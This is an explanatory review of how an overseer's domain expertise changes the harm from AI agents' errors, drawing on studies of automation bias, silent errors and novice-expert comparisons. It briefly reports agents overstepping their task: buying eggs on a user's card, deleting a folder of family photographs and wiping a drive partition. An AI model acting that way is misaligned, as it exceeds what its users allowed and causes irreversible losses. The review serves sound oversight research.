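# How an overseer's domain expertise affects the harm from delegating to AI agents

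## What are delegation, oversight and expertise?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools or changing files and accounts, with little step-by-step instruction. The overseer is the person who delegates the task and has to check the agent's work or stop the agent. Many of an agent's mistakes do harm only if the overseer fails to notice them. Noticing them can require knowledge of the subject, so people who know little about a task may suffer more from an agent's errors than people who know it well. This is hard to test, partly because researchers use the word "expertise" for several different things.

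*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a senior designer at a large technology company who used an agent to build a statistical model. The model had to predict which employees would leave a company, using data about how they worked. The designer scored near the bottom of the study's twenty participants on data-science expertise. The designer pasted the whole brief into the agent and asked for a plan, then sent one more message asking whether the result met all the requirements. Within half an hour, the designer had a finished notebook (a document that combines code, its results and explanation), which the graders marked 100 percent complete. The designer scored zero when the researchers asked how the model worked.

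The notebook also had a serious flaw. The data did not record who had left the company, as the brief mentioned, so the agent built a stand-in for "left" from the same variables it then used to predict leaving. Suppose an agent labels everyone who works late and attends few meetings as a leaver. A model given hours and meetings will then "predict" the leavers almost perfectly by recovering the agent's rule, without learning anything about who quits. When the researchers tried out the task, models of this kind had reported accuracy of around 90 percent or more. An overseer will probably be pleased with that number unless they know what such models usually achieve, which would give them reason to be suspicious of it.

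An error like this one, which triggers no warning and fails no test, is a silent error. The overseer can find it only by examining the work. In the programming experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), some of the agent's wrong code passed the checks that participants had to run, and some failed them and came with a comment pointing to the problem. Participants who missed a silent error were usually confident in their solution, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such tasks. Silent errors were also common in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), a test on Eurostat data: about one in five of the programs that ran without trouble gave a wrong answer under the best setup, and almost two in three did under the worst.

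### From asking to delegating

Definitions of an agent differ in detail. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for the thirty products it catalogues. A system must work with minimal oversight, pursue a high-level goal, be able to change its environment, and handle vague requests across a range of tasks. In practice, pursuing a high-level goal means making at least three tool calls in a row without instructions for each. Systems can meet each condition to different degrees. The index also uses an existing scale that describes autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.

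Delegating a task differs from asking for advice in who takes the last step. If someone asks a chatbot whether to refinance a mortgage, bad advice does harm only if the person acts on it, whereas an agent can do harm by acting itself. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 695 reported incidents, describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby. The agent bought a dozen for about $31 on the journalist's card. If it had only reported that eggs were available at that price, the answer would have been unhelpful, but the journalist would not have been charged.

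*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes consulting an AI, having it draft something, and having it act on one's behalf. Drafting falls between the other two because a person still has to send the draft. The person hands over what *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) calls task execution authority only when the AI acts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also includes responsibility and accountability in the transfer. That is contestable for AI agents. An agent has no money and no professional license, so when it errs, the loss falls on the overseer or a third party, whatever the overseer thought they were handing over.

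People delegate many decisions to AI agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent Claude Code. People made about 70 percent of the decisions on what to do but only 20 percent of the decisions on how to do it, and each message from a person set off around ten actions. An overseer who gets advice from an AI can check every output, but an agent may take ten steps between checks, and a mistake in the second step can affect the eight that follow.

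### Before, during and after the run

An overseer has three chances to prevent or limit harm. Before the run, the overseer can set requirements for the result and restrict what the agent can access or change. OpenAI lets users of its workspace agents choose which tools and data an agent can use and require it to ask permission before sensitive steps, such as sending an email or editing a spreadsheet. This request is called an approval prompt.

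During the run, the overseer can answer those prompts, watch the agent and interrupt it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes a user who can pause the agent, ask for a progress summary, or stop it and keep the partial results. These controls help only if the overseer can see that something is going wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a person who asked an agent to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with some fifteen years of family photographs was gone. They also warn that overseers can come to approve an agent's requests without checking them.

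After the run, the overseer can inspect the work, test it, correct it and perhaps undo it. Undoing it is the least dependable of these options. In another of the incidents, an agent clearing one project's cache deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. By contrast, a flawed notebook can be fixed just as easily a month later, provided nobody has acted on it.

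*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which concerns people who supervise automated machinery, to argue that most useful supervision happens before the run, in planning and teaching, and after it, in learning from what happened. If that is right, novices are at a disadvantage, because planning well requires knowing which requirements matter, and learning from a bad result requires recognizing that it is bad. The designer with the notebook had the opportunity to do both but didn't know what to ask for beyond the text of the brief.

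### Automation bias

People overlooked machines' errors long before AI agents existed. One reason is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

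It leads to two kinds of mistake. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong output without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka that followed early work with pilots, describes a laboratory task that produced both kinds of mistake. Eighty students flew a simplified simulated aircraft, keeping it on target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six of the hundred events, and these students missed an average of 2.44 of the six, against 0.18 for the students without an aid. On six other events, the aid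 recommended something that the gauges contradicted. The students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and only one student never did. Although the aid led to these mistakes, the group that had it got more of the hundred events right overall, about 89 against 84.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system that was supposed to warn them of dangerous prescriptions. When the system was wrong, they missed between 24.5 and 33.3 percent more prescribing errors than with no support, depending on how difficult the case was and whether they were interrupted. They also followed false alerts more than half the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias with newer AI tools too, and notes that its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

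With agents, errors of commission and omission tend to occur together. The designer made an error of commission by following a wrong output. The designer also asked the agent whether its own work met the requirements and was reassured when no problem came up, which looks much like an error of omission. A clean run or a passing test can reassure an overseer in the same way, because neither reports a problem.

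### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is a tendency in people, while researchers use "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" to describe what happens to a particular output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance as rejecting AI output that is right.

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
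|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: good work goes to waste |
| **The AI is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error gets through | Appropriate rejection: the person stops the error |

Under-reliance can do as much harm as over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. More commonly, an overseer redoes all of the agent's work by hand, just in case, and so gains nothing from delegating.

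Some researchers use a stricter version of the table. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), people decide alone before seeing the AI's advice, and over-reliance means abandoning a correct decision for a wrong recommendation. This definition isolates the AI's influence, but it leaves out people who were wrong at first and stayed wrong, who will often be novices when the task is unfamiliar. It also fits delegation poorly, since people usually hand a task to an agent without first working out their own answer.

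Over-reliance covers more than automation bias. Some people accept wrong output because they did not check it, while others check carefully and still cannot tell that it is wrong. Another designer in the study by Ma and colleagues trusted AI less than any other participant did, read through what the agent had written, and admitted that she could not "really pick out issues". More vigilance would have helped her little, so a warning that gets an inattentive expert to check the output may be useless to an attentive novice.

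### Four meanings of expertise

Domain knowledge is knowledge of the delegated task's subject, such as what a sound attrition model looks like or which two drugs must not be combined. It is what most plausibly helps a person spot an error, but it is hard to measure directly. Studies therefore often use years of practice or credentials, which are easy to record, or people's ratings of their own competence. Tool experience is how much a person has used AI systems or a particular agent. It doesn't imply domain knowledge, since someone can be skilled at using an agent to prepare tax returns and know nothing about tax.

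Anthropic gives an example of how expertise at a task can differ from programming experience. An accountant who has never used Python, a programming language, tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. (Reconciling accounts means checking that two sets of records agree.) The accountant then catches the unusual month-end case that the script gets wrong. This person is a beginner by years of programming, and would presumably say so in a questionnaire about coding skill, but is an expert at the task itself, which is getting the books right. A senior software engineer asking a first question about Rust, another programming language, has long experience but is a beginner in the subject of the question.

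The accountant's expertise has limits, though. A script could reconcile every account correctly and also leave the company's bank password in a file that anyone can read, which the totals would not show. Many delegated tasks span more than one domain, so an overseer can be an expert in the part that prompted the request and a novice in the rest.

Job titles and years of experience also mislead in practice. In the study by Ma and colleagues, two product managers scored higher on data-science expertise than four of the five data scientists, while a software engineer with more than ten years in the role scored among the novices. The score averages years of experience, confidence, and how often people did such work with and without AI, all self-reported. If high scorers catch more errors, it will be hard to tell which of these components explains it. Dissanayake and colleagues asked about Python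 skill and experience with agents separately, and only Python skill, which was also self-rated, was associated with fixing silent errors.

Anthropic avoids questionnaires by having its model Claude read each session and rate the user's expertise at that particular task. This gets closer to domain knowledge than a job title does. But the rating is partly based on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, so if experts are found to correct the agent more often, that result is partly due to how expertise was rated.

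The question of who suffers more from an agent's errors is mainly about domain knowledge. In this sense, an expert knows a lot about the domain of the task at hand and a novice knows little, so the same person may be an expert at one task and a novice at the next. Agents put people in the novice's position more often. Ma and colleagues cite an estimate that 16.8 percent of workplace ChatGPT use already involves people doing work outside their own occupation.

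Agents are also moving out of the workplace. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers who pay $20 a month on December 2, 2026. Until then, a personal account had needed a $100 plan, whose subscribers the company called "power users", a term that refers to experience with the tool. Dots can send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. They keep working between conversations, and American subscribers can approve purchases through a ChatGPT wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests using them for refund claims, among other things. In its example, the agent finds that a television has dropped in price, checks the shop's price-match policy, and files the request once the user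 approves, though the user may never have read the policy.

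## How can the extra harm to novices be measured?

Suppose an agent files a refund claim on the wrong grounds. What the user loses depends on how likely the agent was to make that mistake given the user's instructions, whether the user caught it before approving, how much money was at stake, and whether the shop accepts a second claim. Multiplying these gives a simple model of the expected harm from one delegated task:

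expected harm = *p* × *m* × *s* × (1 − *r*)

Here *p* is the chance that the agent errs under the overseer's direction, and *m* is the miss rate, the share of those errors that the overseer fails to catch and correct. *s* is the harm from a missed error, and *r* is the share of that harm that someone later undoes.

### How expertise enters the model

Domain expertise can change every term. It can lower *p* because people who know a subject write briefs that leave less for the agent to guess. Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions that involved similar work of similar value. Sessions with a novice reached "verified success" 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success means that a classifier judged that the user had got what they wanted and found at least one piece of hard evidence for it, such as a passing test. This is only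 indirect evidence about *p*, because the outcome also depends on which errors the user caught, and a session can count as a success even if it contains a silent error that the tests missed.

The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closer to measuring *m*. Self-rated beginners in Python fixed 16.7 percent of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced ones 57.1 percent, so their miss rates were about 83, 61 and 43 percent. But there were only six beginners, who made two fixes between them, and a third would have raised their fix rate to 25 percent. The fix rate also varied greatly with the error, from 8 percent in the hardest task to 75 percent in the easiest.

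Expertise could raise or lower severity. An expert may know to let the agent work on a copy of the database, but experts also tend to have bigger jobs and wider access, so their agents can do more damage. As for repair, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions are irreversible. Someone who knew how could in principle undo much of the rest. Among Claude Code sessions that ran into visible trouble, such as a failed test, 4 percent of novices' sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 15 percent of experts'. Those users knew something was wrong while the agent was still working, so the figures are at best a rough guide to *r* for damage discovered weeks later.

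In an invented example, a novice with *p* = 0.10, *m* = 0.8, *s* = $1,000 and *r* = 0.2 has an expected loss of $64 per task. An expert with *p* = 0.06, *m* = 0.5, the same *s* and *r* = 0.6 has an expected loss of $12. The novice's expected loss is more than five times the expert's, although none of the multiplied terms (*p*, *m*, *s* and 1 − *r*) differs by more than a factor of two. An experiment that measured only miss rates would have found a 1.6-fold difference.

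If the expert delegates five tasks for each one the novice delegates, the expert's total expected loss is $60, almost as much as the novice's. With a sixth task, it is larger than the novice's. Experts may well delegate more, since in Anthropic's data an expert's message set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's. Someone deciding whether to delegate a particular task needs the expected loss per task, but an employer or insurer needs the total because they have to pay it.

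The terms also depend on each other. People who leave a requirement out of a brief probably won't notice when the result lacks it, so an agent working for a novice may tend to make errors the novice can't detect. An experiment that plants the same errors in everyone's results removes that link, and may understate how many errors novices miss in practice.

### Different meanings of "harmed more"

Most experiments leave severity and repair aside and compare how people do when the AI is wrong. Even then, "novices are harmed more" can mean several things, and they can contradict each other. These figures are invented too:

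| Tasks done correctly, out of 100 | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI, when it is right | 85 | 95 |
| With the AI, when it is wrong | 20 | 50 |
| Alone, on the tasks the AI gets wrong | 30 | 90 |

The novice's accuracy is 65 percentage points lower when the AI's output is wrong than when it is right, while the expert's is 45 points lower. The novice also misses 80 errors to the expert's 50, or 1.6 times as many. By both measures, the novice is harmed more. But compared with working alone, the novice gets only 10 fewer tasks right when given wrong output, while the expert gets 40 fewer. The novice's drop is smaller because the novice would have failed most of these tasks anyway.

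Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, use a definition of this last kind. They study systems that give people a shortlist of answers to choose from, and they count harm only where a person would have succeeded alone but fails with the system. They don't subtract the cases in which the system helped. By this definition, the novice in the table is harmed on between 10 and 30 tasks and the expert on between 40 and 50. The exact numbers depend on assumptions, because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without help.

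Whether novices or experts appear to suffer more can depend on whether harm is measured as a difference or a ratio. When the AI goes from right to wrong, the novice's error rate rises from 15% to 80% and the expert's from 5% to 50%. The novice's increase is larger in percentage points (65 against 45), but the expert's is larger as a ratio (tenfold against about fivefold). Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, argues that researchers should choose a scale before they ask a causal question. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if an exposure and a group characteristic both cause an outcome, the effect of the exposure must differ between the groups on at least one of the two scales. Wrong advice and lack of knowledge both plausibly cause errors, so a researcher who tries both scales is almost bound to find some difference between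 novices and experts. Percentage points are usually better for counting damage, because an extra error does the same damage however few there were before.

Comparing delegation with working alone can understate the harm. The designer who used an agent to predict which employees would leave could not have built such a model alone, so by this measure the flawed notebook did no harm. But the company might use the model's predictions to choose whom to try to keep, and they could mislead it in a way that having no model would not. The baseline also matters if the novice could have hired a professional. If the novice in the table would otherwise have hired someone as good as the expert, the loss is 70 tasks instead of 10.

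All of these losses come from tasks on which the AI errs. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers instead ask whether the person and the AI together do better than the person alone across all tasks. A novice who misses most of the AI's errors can still do better with the AI than alone if it is right often enough.

### Discrimination and willingness to accept

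An overseer can have a miss rate of zero by rejecting everything, without learning anything about the work. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell right output from wrong, called discrimination, from a general willingness to accept output. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using the theory to study how people oversee AI.

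The calculation needs two numbers: *H*, the share of right output that a person accepts, and *F*, the share of wrong output that the same person accepts. A function *z* converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes about 1.28. Discrimination is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). The threshold for accepting is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], which is negative for people who lean toward accepting and positive for people who lean toward rejecting. Here are three invented overseers:

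| Overseer | Accepts right output | Accepts wrong output | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Suspicious | 50% | 22% | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Knowledgeable | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |

The suspicious overseer lets through the fewest errors but rejects half of the correct output, and is barely better than the trusting overseer at telling correct output from wrong output. The suspicious overseer would still rank first in an experiment that showed people only wrong output.

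Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a sign that knowledge affects only discrimination, the ability to tell true cases from false ones. They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, and gave some of them recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Overall accuracy was similar with and without recommendations, but people who received them accepted a theme on weaker evidence. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds for accepting a theme were no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. Their conclusion goes a little further than the result, because where people set their threshold is not the same as how far a recommendation moves it, and the participants were laypeople recruited online.

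Even the effect on discrimination may not carry over to judging an AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 10 datasets covering 1,229 people, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. People switched to the AI's answer 34 percent of the time when only the AI was right, and kept their initial answer 80 percent of the time when only they were right. These rates give a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take either. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, high and low performers did not differ systematically on these measures. High performers were still more accurate with advice, probably in part because they started with better answers. An overseer who delegates a task without first working out an answer may lose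 much of that advantage.

### Influence and agreement

How often people agree with an AI is a poor measure of how much it changed their decisions, because they might have made the same ones without it. A cardiologist, for example, may read a heart trace correctly before seeing the AI give the same reading. Counting how often people switch to the AI's answer is better, but as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out, neither count shows whether they were right to follow the AI.

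Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), deal with both problems by recording a person's decision before and after the AI's advice. They code each case with three digits, for the first decision, the advice and the final decision, using 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A case is coded 100 if the person was right at first but was misled by wrong advice, and 101 if they resisted that advice. It is coded 000 if the person was wrong at first, got wrong advice and stayed wrong. A simple count of accepted errors would lump the 000 and 100 cases together.

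The measure of automation bias covers cases where a person's first decision was right and the AI's advice was wrong. It compares the odds that the final decision was wrong with the odds that it was right, so a value above 1 means that wrong advice misled people more often than they resisted it. The influence index measures how far people moved toward the AI, whether or not the AI was right. It is the agreement between the AI and the final decision minus the agreement between the AI and the first decision, with both corrected for chance. Appropriate influence measures whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice more often than they would have by chance.

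They applied the measures to four medical studies with simulated AI support, covering more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians (the samples they describe add up to 314).

| Study | Clinicians | Final agreement with the AI | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

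The orthopedists reading X-rays and the radiologists reading MRI scans ended up agreeing with the AI about equally often. But the orthopedists had moved toward it, while the radiologists had mostly agreed with it from the start and tended to ignore it when they initially disagreed.

In the ECG study, the gap between novices and experts was also wider on the influence index than in agreement with the AI. Novices who got advice without explanations agreed with the AI in 82 percent of cases and experts in 72 percent, while their influence indexes were 0.41 and 0.13. Novices changed their minds in about a quarter of cases, and experts in 6 percent.

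Although the AI influenced novices more, most of their changes were for the better, and by a wider margin than the experts'. Novices scored higher on automation bias (0.62 against 0.13), but both values are below 1 and their confidence intervals overlap. With 21 participants and 20 traces, the study is good evidence that the AI influenced novices more, but weak evidence on whether its errors misled them more. In the much larger endoscopy study, trainees and specialists agreed with the AI equally often, and the AI influenced trainees only slightly more (an index of 0.18 against 0.13).

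### What a study needs

People who delegate a task rarely make their own decision first, so researchers who study agents can instead randomly assign some people to work without the agent, as Skitka did with the simulated aircraft. They need this unaided baseline for both novices and experts.

Researchers also need to plant errors, so that they know which outputs are wrong, and mix them with correct work, so that participants who distrust everything don't seem knowledgeable. The errors should vary, because the catch rate differed so much between tasks in the programming experiment. Researchers should measure expertise before the experiment starts, preferably with a test of the subject, because novices may overestimate their knowledge.

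Finally, each group has to be large enough. By the usual standards (an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 percent significance level), distinguishing a miss rate of 80 percent from one of 50 percent takes about 40 people per group if each person judges one wrong output. Comparing losses relative to working alone takes more people: about 60 in each of four groups (novices and experts, with and without the agent) to distinguish the invented losses of 10 and 40 points. Giving each person several tasks would reduce these numbers, but by less than it might seem, because one person's results tend to be similar.

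Dissanayake and colleagues planted errors among correct work, but all their participants used the agent and rated their own skill. Only six were beginners and seven were advanced. Even a much larger experiment of this kind would mainly measure *m*. Evidence on how much harm missed errors cause, and how much of that harm people reverse, has to come from real use, where nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed.

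## Are less experienced people misled more by wrong AI advice?

Most of the experiments that give people wrong AI advice and compare levels of experience come from medicine. In nearly all of them, wrong advice misled less experienced people more, often about twice as much. The main exception is one of the larger experiments, where the result depends on whether one compares wrong advice with right advice or with no advice.

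### Wrong advice compared with right advice

The usual reference point is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

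When the AI suggested the correct category, radiologists at all three experience levels chose it about 80 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the 11 inexperienced radiologists and from 81.3 to 24.8 percent among the 11 with moderate experience. Among the five most experienced, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, so even they got more than half of these cases wrong. Five people is a small group, but their results were similar to one another. The 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard deviations, are about 34 to 57 percent for the most experienced group and 10 to 29 percent for the least experienced, so the gap is unlikely to be pure chance.

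Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2. Someone who trusts the AI that much more than themselves has good reason to defer to it, particularly after it has made ten correct suggestions in a row.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026) found a much wider gap. The researchers gave 20 radiology residents 15 written cases, each describing a patient and the scan findings. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases and two radiologists checked them. Each case came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a short interpretation. Half of the time, the researchers showed an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.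 Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast radiology.

The early-stage residents recommended the correct next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3 percent of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3 percent when it was wrong. The advanced residents went from 90.7 to 89.3 percent, a difference of one answer in 75. In a regression that also included the type of case, the advanced residents' odds of following a wrong estimate were about a tenth of the early-stage residents' (odds ratio 0.09, confidence interval 0.03 to 0.30).

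The residents also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents gave right estimates a median rating of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1, while early-stage residents gave them 4 and 3. So the advanced residents were better at telling right estimates from wrong ones, not more distrustful of the AI in general. In 19.4 percent of the cases that residents classified correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still chose the next step that the estimate implied.

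Neither experiment had people work without the AI, so the early-stage residents' fall from 77 to 45 percent combines errors that wrong advice caused with errors that right advice prevented. Even with a right estimate, they put only 44 percent of the malignant cases in the correct BI-RADS group. Many of their mistakes with a wrong estimate probably came from gaps in their knowledge, and they might have made the same mistakes without the AI.

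### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Researchers can separate the two by also recording how people do without AI. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan once with a commercial AI tool and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The tool's errors were real rather than simulated. On half of the scans, it had flagged something harmless, such as a loop in a vessel.

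Without the AI, the three least experienced radiologists, who had spent a year or less in neuroradiology, were certain in 19 of 30 ratings that the harmless structure was not an aneurysm. When the AI had flagged it as one, they were certain in only 7. The three moderately experienced radiologists went from 18 to 14, and the three most experienced stayed at 19. With the flags, the least experienced group also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times, up from 9, while the most experienced group recommended it 6 times, down from 8.

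Working alone, all three groups were about equally good at dismissing these structures, so differences in starting skill on this measure can't explain the result. But each group had only three people. A true drop of ten points among the most experienced would amount to three ratings, which chance could easily hide. Some of the more experienced radiologists also said that in practice they might order a follow-up for an unlikely finding just to avoid legal trouble, so they may resist wrong advice less at work than they did in the experiment.

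Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared 54 radiography students with 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each person judged three examinations of arms and hands, drawn at random from a set of 21. They first decided alone whether anything was wrong, then saw a heatmap of the areas the AI had relied on, and finally saw its diagnosis. The AI was a real system that had done well in the laboratory but was wrong on 9 of the 21. On those nine, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0 to 49.4 percent and the radiographers' from 68.6 to 64.3 percent.

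The students' loss of 9.6 points is more than twice the radiographers' 4.3, but both figures rest on few decisions. Students made 53 of these final decisions and radiographers 39, so the losses correspond to about five decisions and fewer than two. The figures are also averages over examinations, and pooling all the decisions instead gives much closer losses of 6.4 and 4.1 points. The groups differed more clearly in how often they said the AI's diagnosis had changed theirs, which was 32.7 percent of the time for students and 19.3 percent for radiographers, though this includes changes for the better.

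The exception to the general pattern is a Swedish study in which the most experienced doctors lost the most accuracy, 20 percentage points compared with the students' 18. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, had 259 doctors and medical students diagnose 21 photographs of eardrums, first without help and then immediately again with suggestions from an invented AI, which was wrong on three images. On those three, accuracy fell from 35 to 17 percent among students, from 40 to 24 percent among doctors with up to five years of clinical work, from 42 to 27 percent among those with six to ten years, and from 56 to 36 percent among those with eleven or more.

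Wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced doctors, although Hedman and colleagues say they did not. Their claim rests on a measure of automation bias that covers only cases in which a person was right at first. The measure falls steadily with experience, from 1.4 for students to 0.9 for the most experienced doctors, which means that students gave up a right answer about 58 percent of the time and the most experienced doctors about 47 percent. Because these doctors had more right answers to give up, their lower rate did not result in a smaller loss.

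Comparing wrong advice with right advice would have hidden this. With the AI's help, students got 83 percent of images right when its advice was right and 17 percent when it was wrong, a gap of 66 points. The most experienced doctors got 87 and 36 percent, a gap of 51 points. The three images with wrong advice were also harder than the others, which widens the gap for everyone. The mammography result could have a similar explanation, since the inexperienced radiologists may have needed the AI's help to reach 80 percent.

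### Cadets and the general public

The main comparison outside medicine grew out of a survey experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). About 9,000 adults in nine countries had a few seconds to decide, from features such as wing and tail shape, whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then got a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

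In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with somewhat more background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to people with a little knowledge overestimating what they understand. But their measure of AI background combines a short quiz on AI, how much people had heard about it, and whether they had programmed or used AI applications, which is closer to tool experience than to domain expertise. The rates also include changes to both right and wrong answers. Only 25 people got both quiz questions fully right, so there is little evidence about people who understand AI well.

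The survey's closest measure of domain expertise is people's score in five practice rounds without advice. People were about one percentage point less likely to change an answer after AI advice for each practice round they got right. So someone who got all five right was only about five percentage points less likely to switch than someone who got none.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents to the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the survey respondents in 9.0 percent. These rates understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because they are shares of all the easier rounds,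 including those in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for survey respondents, after a regression adjusted for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores.

It's hard to say what protected the cadets. They weren't trained aircraft spotters, and they got the same five practice rounds as everyone else. They did get 77 percent of those rounds right, against 52 percent for the public, which is barely better than chance. But in the regression, being a cadet was the only significant predictor of who would follow wrong advice, and neither practice scores nor AI background predicted it.

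Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training may be responsible. But the cadets differed from the public in other ways. All of them attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. They took part three years later, when AI tools were more familiar, and more of them studied science or engineering (59 percent, compared with 36 percent of the public). They may also have paid more attention, because the course director had invited them and offered a small amount of course credit. Skill might still matter, since five practice rounds are only a crude measure of it.

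### How far the results can be trusted

The table lists the experiments by the share of advice that was wrong. The losses are in percentage points of accuracy, with two exceptions. For the brain scans, the loss is the fall in the share of ratings that firmly ruled out an aneurysm. For the aircraft, it is the adjusted share of wrong advice that people followed.

| Task | People, from least to most experienced | Advice that was wrong | Baseline | Loss in points, in the same order | Ratio of least to most experienced |
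|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eardrum photographs | 73 students; 78, 74 and 34 doctors | 14% | No advice | 18, 16, 15, 20 | 0.9 |
| Mammograms | 11, 11 and 5 radiologists | 24% | Right advice | 59.9, 56.5, 36.8 | 1.6 |
| Arm and hand X-rays | 54 students, 40 radiographers | 43% | No advice | 9.6, 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Aircraft | 702 members of the public, 236 cadets | About 50% | First answer | 18.2, 8.3 | 2.2 |
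| Written breast cases | 10 and 10 residents | 50% | Right advice | 32.0, 1.3 | 24 |
| Brain scans | 3, 3 and 3 radiologists | 50% of scans | No advice | 40.0, 13.3, 0 | Undefined |

The last two ratios mean little because the most experienced people lost one answer or none. In the other four experiments, the least experienced people lost between 0.9 and 2.2 times as much as the most experienced. A ratio of two is plausible, but so is a much smaller one, especially when losses are compared with how people would have done alone.

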